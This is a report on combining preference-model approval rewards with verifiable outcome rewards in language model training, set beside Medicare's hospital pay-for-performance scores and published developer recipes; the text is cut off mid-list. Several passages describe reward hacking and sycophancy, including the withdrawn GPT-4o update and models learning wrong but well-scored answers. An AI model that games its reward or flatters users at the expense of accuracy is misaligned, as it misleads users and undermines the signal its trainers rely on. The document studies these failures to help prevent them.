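# Combining human-approval rewards with verifiable outcome rewards in AI training

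## What are approval rewards and outcome rewards, and how can one training run use both?

Developers build a large language model in two broad phases. The model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Developers then shape how it answers people, a phase called post-training. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, a scoring system rates them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

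The scores are mainly approval rewards and outcome rewards. An approval reward reflects what people like. It usually comes from a preference model, a second network trained on human judgements about which of two replies is better, and sometimes from users' direct feedback. An outcome reward, also called a verifiable reward, comes from checking the result, such as whether an answer matches the known one or whether a program passes its tests. The verifier is the program or procedure that does the checking.

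The two scores can rank the same replies in opposite orders. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on post-training, illustrates verification with the problem of finding the sum of all prime numbers less than 20, which is 77. Suppose a user counts 1 as a prime, gets 78, and asks the model to confirm it. One reply praises the user's careful work and gives 78 as the final answer. Another explains that 1 is not a prime and gives 77. The verifier returns 0 for the first reply and 1 for the second. A preference model might return 1.2 for the warm reply and 0.4 for the correction (these two numbers are invented, and the rest of the section uses them).

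Real preference models do sometimes score a reply that repeats the user's mistake above one that corrects it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested this with questions about general knowledge, rather than arithmetic, in which the user had signalled a wrong belief. For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available preference models. The endorsing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. Corrections scored higher on most prompts, but a third is still a large share on which to reward a model for repeating the user's mistake.

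### How scores change the model

Researchers call the model being trained a policy and write it as $\pi(y \mid x)$, the probability that it gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. Training repeats a short cycle.

1. Sample several responses to a prompt from the current policy.
2. Score each one.
3. Adjust the model's parameters so that the better responses become more probable and the worse ones less.
4. Go back to step 1 with the updated policy.

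"Better" needs a baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, takes the baseline from the other responses to the same prompt. If a group of $G$ responses earns rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

A positive advantage raises the probability of a response and a negative one lowers it. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI (2025) sampled 16 responses per question. If 4 of the 16 are correct and the reward is 1 or 0, each correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is about +3.87. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

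Repeated many times, the cycle can carry the policy far from the model that pretraining produced, into odd text that happens to score well. The usual restraint is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Lambert writes the objective as expected reward minus the penalty. In the notation used here, that is

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

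where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference policy, normally the model as it stood before this stage, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the new policy closer to it. (Some papers, including the one by Shapira and colleagues, write $\beta^{-1}$ where Lambert writes $\beta$, so that a larger value there means a weaker penalty.)

This objective has an exact solution, which multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the reference policy produces the warm reply and the correction equally often, and training uses only the approval reward, which scores the warm reply 0.8 higher. With $\beta = 1$, the warm reply becomes about 2.2 times as likely as the correction. With a weaker penalty, $\beta = 0.1$, it becomes about 3,000 times as likely.

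Penalties are often weak. DeepSeek-AI set the coefficient at 0.001 and replaced the reference policy with the latest one every 400 steps. *AgentMath* (2025), which describes a model that solves maths problems with software tools, omits the penalty to encourage exploration.

### Where the scores come from

To fit a preference model, developers show people a prompt with two replies and record which one they choose. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, links those choices to scores:

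$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

With scores of 1.2 and 0.4, the preference model therefore predicts that people would choose the warm reply 69 percent of the time. The model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$, where $r_c$ is the score of the chosen reply and $r_r$ the score of the rejected one. If the labeller chose the warm reply, the loss is 0.37. If the labeller chose the correction, the loss is 1.17, and the update raises the correction's score relative to the warm reply's. Over many comparisons, the scores come to reflect the labellers' preferences, whether they favour accuracy or charm.

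Lambert points out that only differences between scores matter in this formula, because adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. So an approval score has no meaningful zero. Its unit is the log-odds of being preferred, and nothing fixes how many of those units a correct answer is worth, so anyone who adds the two rewards together has to choose that number.

Unlike a preference model, a verifier does not have to be trained. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) presents reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as maximising the same objective, except that RLVR replaces the preference model with a verification function. In the simplest case, that function returns 1 if the final answer equals the known answer and 0 otherwise. For maths, the model puts its final answer in a marked box, a pattern-matching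 rule extracts it, and the verifier compares it with the known answer. For code, the verifier runs the program and tests its output. In Lambert's example, a function for Fibonacci numbers has to return 0, 1 and 55 for the inputs 0, 1 and 10. A common rule gives a reward of 1 only if every test passes, but some developers give partial credit for the share passed.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide to post-training, lists three practical advantages of outcome rewards: the same reply always gets the same score, scoring costs almost nothing, and there is no second model to run. The guide also notes that the task must have a checkable result, which open-ended helpfulness mostly lacks. Even on a checkable task, the verifier scores only the result, so a reply that praises the user's method at length and then puts 77 in the box earns the same 1 as a reply that explains the error.

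In this report, an outcome reward comes directly from checking the answer. The term is easily confused with "outcome reward model," which is a trained network that estimates whether an answer is right.

### Reward hacking and sycophancy

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward while the true goal gets worse. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, restate an earlier formal definition. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected measured reward of a policy and $J^*(\pi)$ its expected true reward. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

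$$J(\pi) < J(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J^*(\pi) > J^*(\pi')$$

Training that increases $J$ may then move from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ and do harm. In the primes example, a policy that always corrects the user earns an approval reward of 0.4, and one that always agrees earns 1.2. If the true goal is a right answer, moving from the first policy to the second lowers the true reward from 1 to 0. In practice, the decline often starts late. Lambert describes over-optimization as the true objective improving at first and then deteriorating as training optimizes the proxy further.

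A model can hack a combined reward even when each part is sensible. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on maths problems with equal weights on accuracy, correct formatting and controlled length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers. The run used no approval reward, so it shows a hazard of adding rewards together but not how an approval reward would behave.

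Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. Shapira and colleagues list confirming a mistaken calculation as one form. They measure sycophancy as the probability that a reply endorses the user's stance, averaged over prompts where that stance is false. Others use the word more broadly, to include excessive praise or emotional validation that contains no factual error. A verifier that compares final answers cannot detect these broader forms.

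The best-known case is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that made it validate nearly anything users told it. OpenAI withdrew the update three days after releasing it. In *Lecture 9* of a course on post-training, Lambert notes that the training run had looked good on OpenAI's own metrics.

### Five ways to join the rewards

Write $r_{\text{app}}$ for the approval reward, $r_{\text{out}}$ for the outcome reward and $R$ for the reward that training finally uses.

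1. A weighted sum on the same response: $R = w_{\text{app}}\, r_{\text{app}} + w_{\text{out}}\, r_{\text{out}}$. With both weights at 1, the correction in the primes example beats the warm reply by 1.4 to 1.2. Double the approval weight and the warm reply wins by 2.4 to 1.8. *GDPO* (2026) describes a variant that normalises each reward within its group of responses before adding them.

2. A different reward for each type of prompt: $R = r_{\text{out}}$ if the prompt has a checkable answer, and $R = r_{\text{app}}$ if it does not. The primes problem would go to the verifier and a request for a poem to the preference model. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), on a model that handles both images and text, describes a division of this kind.

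3. A gate, which gives credit for one component only if another is satisfied. Li and colleagues propose a formula that, with correctness as the condition, reads $R = r_{\text{out}}\,(1 + \lambda r_{\text{aux}})/(1+\lambda)$. Here $r_{\text{aux}}$ is a secondary reward, both rewards are 0 or 1, and $\lambda$ is positive. A wrong answer earns 0 whatever else it does well, a correct answer alone earns $1/(1+\lambda)$, and success on both earns 1. Their secondary rewards were things like brevity and speed. An approval score could take that place once rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and a warm reply that gave 77 would then beat a curt one.

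4. A constraint with a threshold: maximise the average of $r_{\text{app}}$ subject to the average of $r_{\text{out}}$ being at least $c$, say 90 percent correct. In practice the constraint becomes an extra term in the reward, with a multiplier $\lambda$ that is zero when the policy would meet the threshold anyway. Shapira and colleagues derive one such correction for sycophancy. They require that the trained model endorse false beliefs no more often than the base model did, and the requirement turns into the reward $r_{\text{app}} - \lambda g$, where $g$ is 1 if the reply endorses a false belief and 0 otherwise.

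5. Successive stages: train on one reward, then bring in the other. DeepSeek-AI held back preference-based rewards until the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final reinforcement-learning stage, having found that longer exposure could lead to reward hacking.

Developers can mix these methods, and DeepSeek-AI did: within that final stage, reasoning problems went to rule-based checks and general requests to preference models.

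The methods differ most in whether approval can make up for a wrong answer. Under a weighted sum, a wrong response can outscore a correct one if the weight on approval or the gap in approval is large enough. A gate prevents this for each response. A constraint limits only an average, so a well-liked but wrong response may still receive a high reward if enough others are right. Separating the rewards by prompt or by stage avoids any trade-off within a single response, but both rewards still update the same parameters, so a habit of agreement learned on conversational prompts could carry over to mathematical ones.

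Combining the two rewards in one run therefore raises three questions. Does the model learn to exploit whichever reward is weaker? How should developers set the weights, and when would a gate or a constraint work better than weighting? Does an outcome check curb sycophancy, including on prompts the verifier can't check? Most of the direct experiments on language models date from 2025 and 2026. Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers older people, has used a similar mixture for longer. Since 2013 it has adjusted hospital payments by a composite score that combines patients' reports of their experience with clinical measures.

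## What happened when hospitals were paid for patient experience and clinical outcomes together?

Medicare's composite score is part of the Hospital Value-Based Purchasing (HVBP) programme. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, withholds a small share of each hospital's payments for inpatient stays, then redistributes the money according to the hospitals' scores. The regulation, *Adjustments to the Base Operating DRG Payment Amounts* (eCFR), set the share at 1 percent for fiscal year 2013, which began in October 2012. The share rose by a quarter of a point each year to 2 percent in 2017 and has stayed there. McLaughlin and Boscoe (2023), in *The geography of Medicare's hospital value‐based purchasing in relation to market demographics*, report that CMS redistributed $1.9 billion among almost 2,800 hospitals in 2019, and that 44 percent of them got back less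 than CMS had withheld.

### How a hospital earns its score

The score combines four groups of measures, which CMS calls domains. Each domain counts for 25 percent of the score for payments between October 2026 and September 2027, according to Quality Reporting Center's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Hospital Value-Based Purchasing (VBP) Program Quick Reference Guide* (2024). The clinical outcomes domain covers survival for 30 days after a heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, chronic lung disease or bypass surgery, and complications of hip and knee replacement. The safety domain covers infections that patients catch in hospital and the treatment of severe sepsis. The efficiency domain has one measure, Medicare's spending per patient.

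The fourth domain, patient experience, is measured by a survey called the Hospital Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems (HCAHPS). HCAHPS Online's *HCAHPS and Hospital VBP* (2024) lists the six current dimensions: communication with nurses, communication with doctors, communication about medicines, information at discharge, a combined item for cleanliness and quiet, and an overall rating. Only the most favourable answer counts, so improving a patient's answer from the worst to the second best doesn't raise the score. HCAHPS resembles an approval reward less than it may seem to, since five of the six dimensions concern particular parts of the stay rather than how much the patient liked the hospital.

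CMS turns all this into money in five steps.

1. For each measure, it takes the median hospital's performance in an earlier period as the threshold and the average of the best tenth as the benchmark. (For spending, it uses the current period.)
2. A hospital at or above the benchmark earns 10 points, and one between the threshold and the benchmark earns 1 to 9. A hospital can also earn up to 9 points for improving on its own past. CMS counts whichever is higher.
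3. CMS adds up the points in each domain and expresses them as a percentage of the points available.
4. It multiplies each domain score by its weight and adds the results to get a Total Performance Score between 0 and 100.
5. It converts the total into a percentage of the hospital's base Medicare payments.

The last step reduces to a short formula. If $T_i$ is a hospital's total and $\bar{T}$ is the average total across hospitals, weighted by their Medicare payments, then

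$$\text{net change}_i = 2\% \times \left(\frac{T_i}{\bar{T}} - 1\right)$$

The regulation's formula includes a divisor of 110 and a slope, but the divisor cancels because CMS must set the slope so that it pays out exactly what it withheld. As in GRPO, only a hospital's standing relative to the group matters, so a hospital can improve and still lose money if the others improve more.

*Overpriced?* (Beauvais, Gilson and colleagues, 2020) reports a mean total score of 37.2 for fiscal year 2018, with a standard deviation of 11.2. If we use that mean for $\bar{T}$, a hospital one standard deviation above average gains only about 0.6 percent of its base Medicare payments.

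The point system also determines how much gains in survival count relative to gains in patient experience. The median hospital keeps 84.5 percent of its pneumonia patients alive for 30 days, and the benchmark is 87.7 percent. For communication with nurses, 77.3 percent of the median hospital's patients give the top answer, and the benchmark is 86.3 percent. The median hospital could therefore earn full marks on the pneumonia measure by preventing about a fifth of its pneumonia deaths, or on the nurse measure by getting the top answer from nine more patients in every hundred. Clinical outcomes and patient experience have six measures each, so the two improvements raise the total score by similar amounts. Trenaman, Harrison and Hoch (2023), in *Medicare Beneficiaries’ Perspectives on the Quality of Hospital Care and Their Implications*, point out that no evidence informed the choice of equal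 weights; the Medicare patients they surveyed put 49 percent of the weight on clinical outcomes and 21 percent on experience.

The formula did not start with four equal weights. *Volatility and Persistence of Value-Based Purchasing Adjustments* (Turner, Broom and colleagues, 2020) lists the weights for the first four years, and the last row below adds the current ones.

| Fiscal year | Patient experience | Clinical process | Outcomes and safety | Spending |
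|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 30% | 70% | – | – |
| 2014 | 30% | 45% | 25% | – |
| 2015 | 30% | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| 2016 | 25% | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| 2027 | 25% | – | 50% (two domains) | 25% |

"Clinical process" means that staff took a recommended step, such as giving a surgical patient an antibiotic within an hour before the incision. In its first year, the programme therefore paid for patient experience and clinical process, but not for outcomes. It added survival in 2014 and gradually shifted weight to it from clinical process, while the weight on experience barely changed. Norton, Lawton and Li (2020) note in *Moneyball in Medicare* that CMS often removed measures because many hospitals had already reached the maximum. When every hospital gets full marks on a measure, it can't distinguish between them, just as GRPO learns nothing from a group of responses that are all correct.

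CMS has suspended hospitals' competition for payments only once. Because the pandemic had disrupted the data, it awarded no total scores for fiscal years 2022 and 2023 and returned to each hospital exactly what it had withheld.

### Strong domains make up for weak ones

Because the total is a weighted sum, a hospital can offset poor results in one domain with good results in another. The following example uses two invented hospitals in a year when the average total is 40.

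| | Clinical outcomes | Safety | Patient experience | Spending | Total | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 40 | 50 | 60 | 20 | 42.5 | +0.125% |
| Hospital B | 60 | 50 | 20 | 20 | 37.5 | −0.125% |

Hospital B does better on survival and complications, and hospital A has happier patients. On $100 million of base payments, A gains $125,000 and B loses the same amount. None of these scores is unusual. In the 2018 data, the average hospital scored 59 on clinical care and 34 on experience, with standard deviations of nearly 20, so A is about one standard deviation below average on clinical care and less than one and a half above average on experience. The arithmetic is the same as in the primes example, where the warm reply with the wrong answer won once the weight on approval doubled.

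Two rules reduce this effect slightly, though neither would affect hospital A. Part of the experience score depends on a hospital's lowest-scoring dimension, and a hospital that inspectors have cited at least three times for putting patients in immediate jeopardy is excluded from the programme for that year.

Missing data can also hide a hospital's poor performance. CMS scores a measure only when a hospital has enough cases, which for most infections means at least one predicted infection in the period. Small hospitals often have too few cases. McLaughlin and Boscoe found that about 19 percent of the hospitals they studied had no safety score. Beauvais and colleagues describe how, when one of the four domains is missing, its weight is split among the other three, so each counts for about 33 percent instead of 25.

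Suppose hospital A were bad at preventing infections and would have scored 10 on safety. Its total across all four domains would be 32.5, and its penalty would be 0.375 percent. If A has too few cases for a safety score, its total is the average of the other three domains, which is 40, and it has no penalty. Rescaling the weights is equivalent to assuming that a hospital would have matched its own average on any domain CMS could not measure. This gives hospitals a higher total than they would otherwise get when the unmeasured domain is their worst.

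The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found the same problem in the real payments. Its report *Hospital Value-Based Purchasing* (2017) found that some hospitals with low quality scores had received bonuses because they scored well on efficiency. About a fifth of the hospitals with bonuses between 2015 and 2017 had below-average quality scores. The programme had added spending to the score in fiscal year 2015, and *The Effects of Adding a Spending Measure to the Hospital Value-Based Purchasing* (Das, Norton and colleagues, 2016) described this as a sharp departure from rewarding quality alone. GAO recommended that CMS change both the formula for the total score and the treatment of missing scores, but spending still carries a quarter of the weight.

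### Did care get better?

Most evaluations found that Hospital Value-Based Purchasing (HVBP) had little effect, but a formula can pay the wrong hospitals even if it doesn't change what any hospital does.

Patient experience improved, but mostly before Medicare's incentive programme began. *Patient hospital experience improved modestly, but no evidence Medicare incentives promoted meaningful gains* (Papanicolas and colleagues, 2017) followed survey results from 2008 to 2014. The Commonwealth Fund, which supported the research, puts the sample at 3,452 hospitals and the rise in overall ratings at 6.1 percentage points. The yearly gain fell from 1.49 points before the programme to 0.55 after it began, according to figures in Becker's Hospital Review's *Value-based purchasing program hasn’t improved patient experience, study finds*. Hospitals outside the programme improved too. The slowdown gives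 no support to the idea that the payments helped, though it doesn't prove they did harm, since hospitals may have made the easy improvements first.

Ryan, Krinsky and colleagues (2017), in *Changes in Hospital Quality Associated with Hospital Value-Based Purchasing*, looked at experience and clinical care together. They compared hospitals in the programme with critical access hospitals, small rural ones that it exempts, after matching the two groups on earlier performance. Their estimates show how much more the exposed hospitals improved over the first four years:

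- Patient experience: −0.092 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval −0.307 to 0.122).
- Clinical process: +0.079 standard deviations (−0.140 to 0.299).
- Heart attack mortality: −0.28 percentage points (−1.72 to 1.15).
- Heart failure mortality: −0.21 points (−0.53 to 0.11).
- Pneumonia mortality: −0.43 points (−0.71 to −0.15).

Only the last estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero. An earlier study by Figueroa and colleagues (2016) also found no significant difference in mortality trends. That study covered 4,267 hospitals, 1,348 of them exempt, according to *Measuring the State Dependence Effect in Hospital Payment Adjustment* (Liu, Nai and Yang, 2022).

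Banerjee, McCormick and colleagues (2019), in *Association between degree of exposure to the Hospital Value Based Purchasing Program*, object, however, to comparisons with exempt critical access hospitals, which have fewer than 25 beds, may operate quite differently, and choose whether to report their results. They instead compared hospitals within the programme, reasoning that those with more Medicare patients have more at stake. Medicare patients accounted for an average of 61 percent of inpatient days in 540 hospitals and 41 percent in 1,362 others. Between 2009 and 2016, the gap in mortality between the two groups changed by 0.03 percentage points for heart attacks, 0.04 for heart failure and 0.11 for pneumonia. None of these changes was statistically significant, and all three slightly favoured the hospitals with less at stake.

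Because both groups faced the incentive, this design captures only part of any effect. It still casts doubt on the one good result from Ryan and colleagues. If the effect grew in proportion to Medicare's share of patients, a true reduction of 0.43 points at the average hospital would have meant a reduction nearly 0.2 points larger in the group with the higher Medicare share. Banerjee and colleagues' confidence interval for pneumonia, −0.04 to 0.27, rules out an extra reduction that large.

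Longer exposure to the incentives doesn't seem to have helped either. Liu and colleagues summarise a study by Bonfrer and colleagues (2018) that compared 214 hospitals that had volunteered for a pilot scheme in 2003 with 975 similar hospitals whose incentives began with HVBP. The two groups did not differ significantly in clinical quality or mortality.

*Combined impact of Medicare's hospital pay for performance programs on quality and safety outcomes* (Waters, Burns and colleagues, 2022) reports the least favourable findings. It covers Hospital Value-Based Purchasing (HVBP) together with two Medicare schemes that penalise readmissions and hospital-acquired conditions, using records from 14 states between 2007 and 2016. Before Medicare announced the incentives, pneumonia deaths had been falling by 5.5 per thousand patients a year; after they took effect, the rate rose by 1.4 per thousand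 a year. Heart attack and heart failure deaths followed the same pattern. Five safety measures improved, five worsened and three showed no significant change. It is hard to see a benefit in these results, but without a comparison group of hospitals, the study can't show that the incentives caused the deterioration. Trends were broadly similar among patients not covered by Medicare, which suggests that other factors were involved.

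### Did hospitals shift their effort?

Under HVBP, hospitals had a reason to focus on patient experience at the expense of clinical care if pleasing patients was easier than keeping more of them alive. If hospitals had done this, Ryan and colleagues should have found experience rising faster than in the exempt hospitals and clinical measures lagging. Experience did not rise faster, but the top of their confidence interval allows an extra gain of about an eighth of a standard deviation over four years, so they could have missed a small shift.

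In a 2015 report, GAO found that most quality trends had not shifted noticeably. Hospital officials said the programme had reinforced work already under way but had not led to major changes. Most bonuses and penalties had been below 0.5% of payments. In a Michigan Medicine article, Justin Dimick, one of Ryan's co-authors, blamed the programme's design, saying the measures were too complex and the incentives probably too small.

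Norton and colleagues provide serious evidence on the other side. The programme pays different hospitals very different amounts for the same improvement. A hospital far below the threshold may gain nothing by moving up a little, while one just above it gains points at once. Using data on about 2,700 hospitals from 2015 to 2018, Norton and colleagues calculated what each would earn by moving up one tenth of the distribution on survival after heart attack, heart failure or pneumonia, or on spending per patient. Hospitals with more to gain on a measure improved more on it the following year. Even a small positive incentive was associated with a jump in improvement compared with none.

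This finding and the null results can both be true. Norton and colleagues compared hospitals inside the programme with one another. If hospitals moved effort from lower-paying measures to higher-paying ones, improvement would be greater where the payment was higher, as they found, while average quality stayed flat, as the other evaluations found. Many hospitals also had no marginal incentive on some measures, which would dilute any average effect.

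Their result also needs some caution. A hospital's potential gain depends on its rank, but so does its tendency to drift back towards the average after an unusually good or bad year, so the two effects are hard to separate. None of the four measures covered patient experience, so we can't tell from the study whether effort moved from clinical care to pleasing patients.

Hospitals may have responded slightly to the payments, but nobody has shown that they generally shifted their effort towards the easier domain. The clearest failure was in the scoring, which let high scores in one domain offset low scores in another, so hospitals with poor quality received bonuses.

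### What carries over to training a model

In a weighted sum, high approval can offset a wrong answer just as high patient-experience scores can offset deaths. Rescaling the remaining weights when a check is missing also has the same effect in a reward formula as in a payment formula. The consequences are worse for a model, because rewarding a response too highly in training makes that response more likely. When Medicare overpays hospital A, it wastes some money, but the hospital may carry on as before.

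The null results on effort carry over to AI training much less well because they come from a weak incentive. One standard deviation on the experience domain is worth about 4.6 points of the total, or a quarter of one percent of a hospital's base Medicare payments, and hospitals have other sources of income. A reinforcement learning policy is trained only on the rewards and penalties it is given. Because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, multiplying every reward by 0.02 would leave the advantages unchanged. A small reward can therefore still shape the policy, unless a penalty or another reward outweighs it.

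Hospitals also get few attempts to improve their scores. A hospital could receive at most 13 total scores between fiscal years 2013 and 2027, and Norton and colleagues estimate that payment lags treatment by roughly two years. DeepSeek-AI's final reinforcement-learning stage ran for 1,700 steps, with many responses scored at each. A hospital also can't treat the same patient in 16 different ways and keep whichever scores best. If Dimick is right that clinicians couldn't tell what the formula rewarded, its complexity also made it harder for hospitals to optimize for the score. Complexity doesn't provide that protection in training, because the model doesn't have to understand the formula as long as some sampled responses score higher than others.

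Noise works differently in hospital payment than in AI training. The patient survey was the steadiest part of the hospitals' composite score. Turner and colleagues followed 2,547 hospitals from 2013 to 2016 and measured how much each one's scores varied from year to year. The typical standard deviation was 8.6 points for patient experience, 12.2 for clinical process, 16.1 for outcomes and 22.1 for efficiency. Deaths are rare, and CMS will score a hospital on as few as 25 cases. If a hospital's true pneumonia death rate is 15.5 percent, the rate measured from 25 cases has a standard error of about 7 percentage points before statistical adjustment, which is more than twice the distance from the median to the benchmark.

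That noise makes the payments erratic. Turner and colleagues estimate that only 13.5 percent of a hospital's adjustment carries over to the next year, after removing stable differences between hospitals. By 2016, a bonus the year before hardly changed a hospital's odds of getting another. Part of this instability came from CMS, which cut the weight of clinical process in the formula from 70 to 10 percent in those years, so a hospital's total could change even if its care did not. Liu and colleagues, using data up to 2018, found more persistence, with a bonus in one year raising the chance of a bonus in the next by 34 percentage points. They looked only at whether a hospital won or lost, not by how much, which may explain some of the difference. On either estimate, a hospital that tried something new would struggle to tell from its payment whether it had worked.

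A model in training gets a less noisy signal than a hospital does, since a preference model, like a verifier, gives the same reply the same score every time. The errors in these scores are mostly systematic, so a preference model that overrates flattery will overrate it at every step. Over thousands of updates, a consistent bias adds up instead of canceling out as random errors tend to, and the model can learn to exploit it. We can therefore infer little from the hospital record about how far a model would go in exploiting a biased approval score.

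Professional norms are the hardest difference between hospitals and AI training to measure. Doctors and nurses have reasons to keep patients alive besides Medicare's payments, and the officials GAO interviewed said the programme supported work they were already doing. This may be why clinical care didn't visibly suffer when hospitals were also paid for patient experience, though incentives too small to matter would explain it equally well. The closest equivalent in AI training is the KL penalty, which is often weak and protects accuracy only to the extent that the reference model was accurate.

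## How have AI developers combined the two rewards?

AI developers usually give each response either an approval reward or an outcome reward, rather than adding the two into one score. In most of the recipes they have published since 2025, a verifier scores maths and programming answers, and a preference model or similar judge scores conversational replies. Both rewards are used in the same training run, though some developers have lately used them in separate runs.

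A training recipe shows what a developer chose but rarely includes a test of the alternatives, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment. The stated reasons are often the useful part, because some developers chose their method after another one went wrong.

### DeepSeek-R1: checks first, preferences last

Lambert calls DeepSeek-R1 the clearest documentation of how to train a reasoning model, and notes that Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B mirrored its four-stage recipe.

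1. Fine-tune a pretrained model on examples of readable reasoning.
2. Run reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with rule-based checks as the main reward.
3. Fine-tune on about 800,000 examples, roughly three quarters of them reasoning problems and the rest general requests.
4. Run reinforcement learning again, adding general requests and preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps.

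For the last stage, *DeepSeek-R1* gives the formula

$$R = R_{\text{reasoning}} + R_{\text{general}} + R_{\text{language}}$$

Although every term in this sum has a weight of 1, the first two never apply to the same response, because a maths problem has no general score and a request for a poem has no reasoning score. The third term applies to every response. It is the share of words in the model's reasoning that belong to the target language, and DeepSeek-AI added it because earlier versions had mixed English and Chinese. In a test on a smaller model, the language term left maths scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores. DeepSeek-AI kept it because people find the output easier to read. The term is a simple count rather than a preference model, but it still gives up some accuracy for something readers like.

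DeepSeek-AI did not use neural reward models on reasoning problems because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training, and because retraining them would have required computing power and complicated the process. For general requests, it had no rule for scoring replies, so it trained a helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of them. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, chose the winners instead of people. It judged each pair four times with the order shuffled, and DeepSeek-AI kept only the pairs with a clear margin. DeepSeek-AI also kept the lengths of the chosen and rejected replies similar overall, so that the reward model would not learn to favour long ones.

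These precautions did not prevent reward hacking. DeepSeek-AI published a training curve on which the helpfulness reward rises while performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, falls. The helpfulness model had been trained only on non-reasoning questions, so giving each reward its own prompts doesn't confine its effects to those prompts. DeepSeek-AI kept the preference stage short for this reason, but the curve doesn't show whether 400 steps was the right length.

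The scores before and after the final stage show no such damage in the released model:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (a model judges open-ended replies) | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (a model judges open-ended replies) | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| IF-Eval (following format instructions) | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (maths) | 95.4 | 97.3 |
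| Codeforces rating | 1746 | 2029 |

The largest percentage-point gains are on the two benchmarks closest to an approval reward. GPT-4-Turbo judged both, but the model also did well with human voters. A week after its release, it shared first place in the style-adjusted ranking on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous replies. Maths and programming also improved. However, the comparison covers all 1,700 steps, so it would not show a loss in the last 400 if the gains in the first 1,300 were larger.

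### Sorting prompts by type

StepFun, another Chinese developer, separated the rewards more strictly. For *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report*, it ran 600 iterations of training on checkable problems and then 300 on conversational prompts. A problem entered the first set only if another language model, asked to verify it four times, agreed with itself every time. For the second set, StepFun filtered out prompts with a definite answer. (Another 500 iterations, also driven by the verifier, taught the model to combine several of its own attempts at a problem.)

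The approval side of this recipe also includes some checks. One is a gate that sets the reward to zero if a reply cites a fabricated reference or link, however much the judge liked it. StepFun also penalises unjustified certainty and answers in the wrong language. It added these rules to limit reward hacking, and they partly fill a gap left by sorting prompts between the two rewards. For example, a request for advice that rests on a false belief may have no answer to match, so it would go to the preference side, where a flattering reply can score well.

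*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), on a text model also from StepFun, describes a similar split. Its conversational reward comes from a generative reward model, a language model that assesses replies in words rather than only with a number. It compares each reply with a fixed reference and penalises excessive length. StepFun also uses a language model as the verifier for science and maths, after finding that this beat a rule-based answer matcher by 2.0 percent on average over 450 training steps. A "verifiable" reward may therefore now also depend on a model's judgement, though of whether an answer is correct rather than whether people would like it.

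NVIDIA changed its method twice in 2026. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), published in April, describes three successive stages: verifiable rewards across many kinds of task, then software engineering, then human feedback. NVIDIA trained on the verifiable tasks together because a mixture helps prevent the model from getting worse at one task while it learns another. It trained software engineering separately because long coding attempts are slow to generate. Two months later, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) described a single stage of verifiable-reward training that also included chat and safety. By October, NVIDIA was applying verifiable and human-feedback rewards jointly, sending each sample to the verifier or reward model for its type of task (*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, 2026).

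Using only one of the two rewards for each prompt has a mathematical advantage under GRPO, the training method used for both DeepSeek-R1 and the Nemotron models. GRPO scores each response only against other responses to the same prompt, so a verifier's zeros and ones don't have to be on the same scale as a preference model's scores, and developers don't have to decide how much approval a correct answer is worth. The balance between the rewards depends largely on how many prompts of each type are in the run, so choosing the mix of prompts is still a way of weighting the rewards, though a less visible one.

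*GLM-5* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, is harder to classify. Z.ai trained first on reasoning, with right-or-wrong rewards, then on tasks that require the model to act through tools, and finally on general requests. In the general stage it blended three kinds of score and gave a reason for each:

- Rule-based rewards are precise, but cover only what a rule can express.
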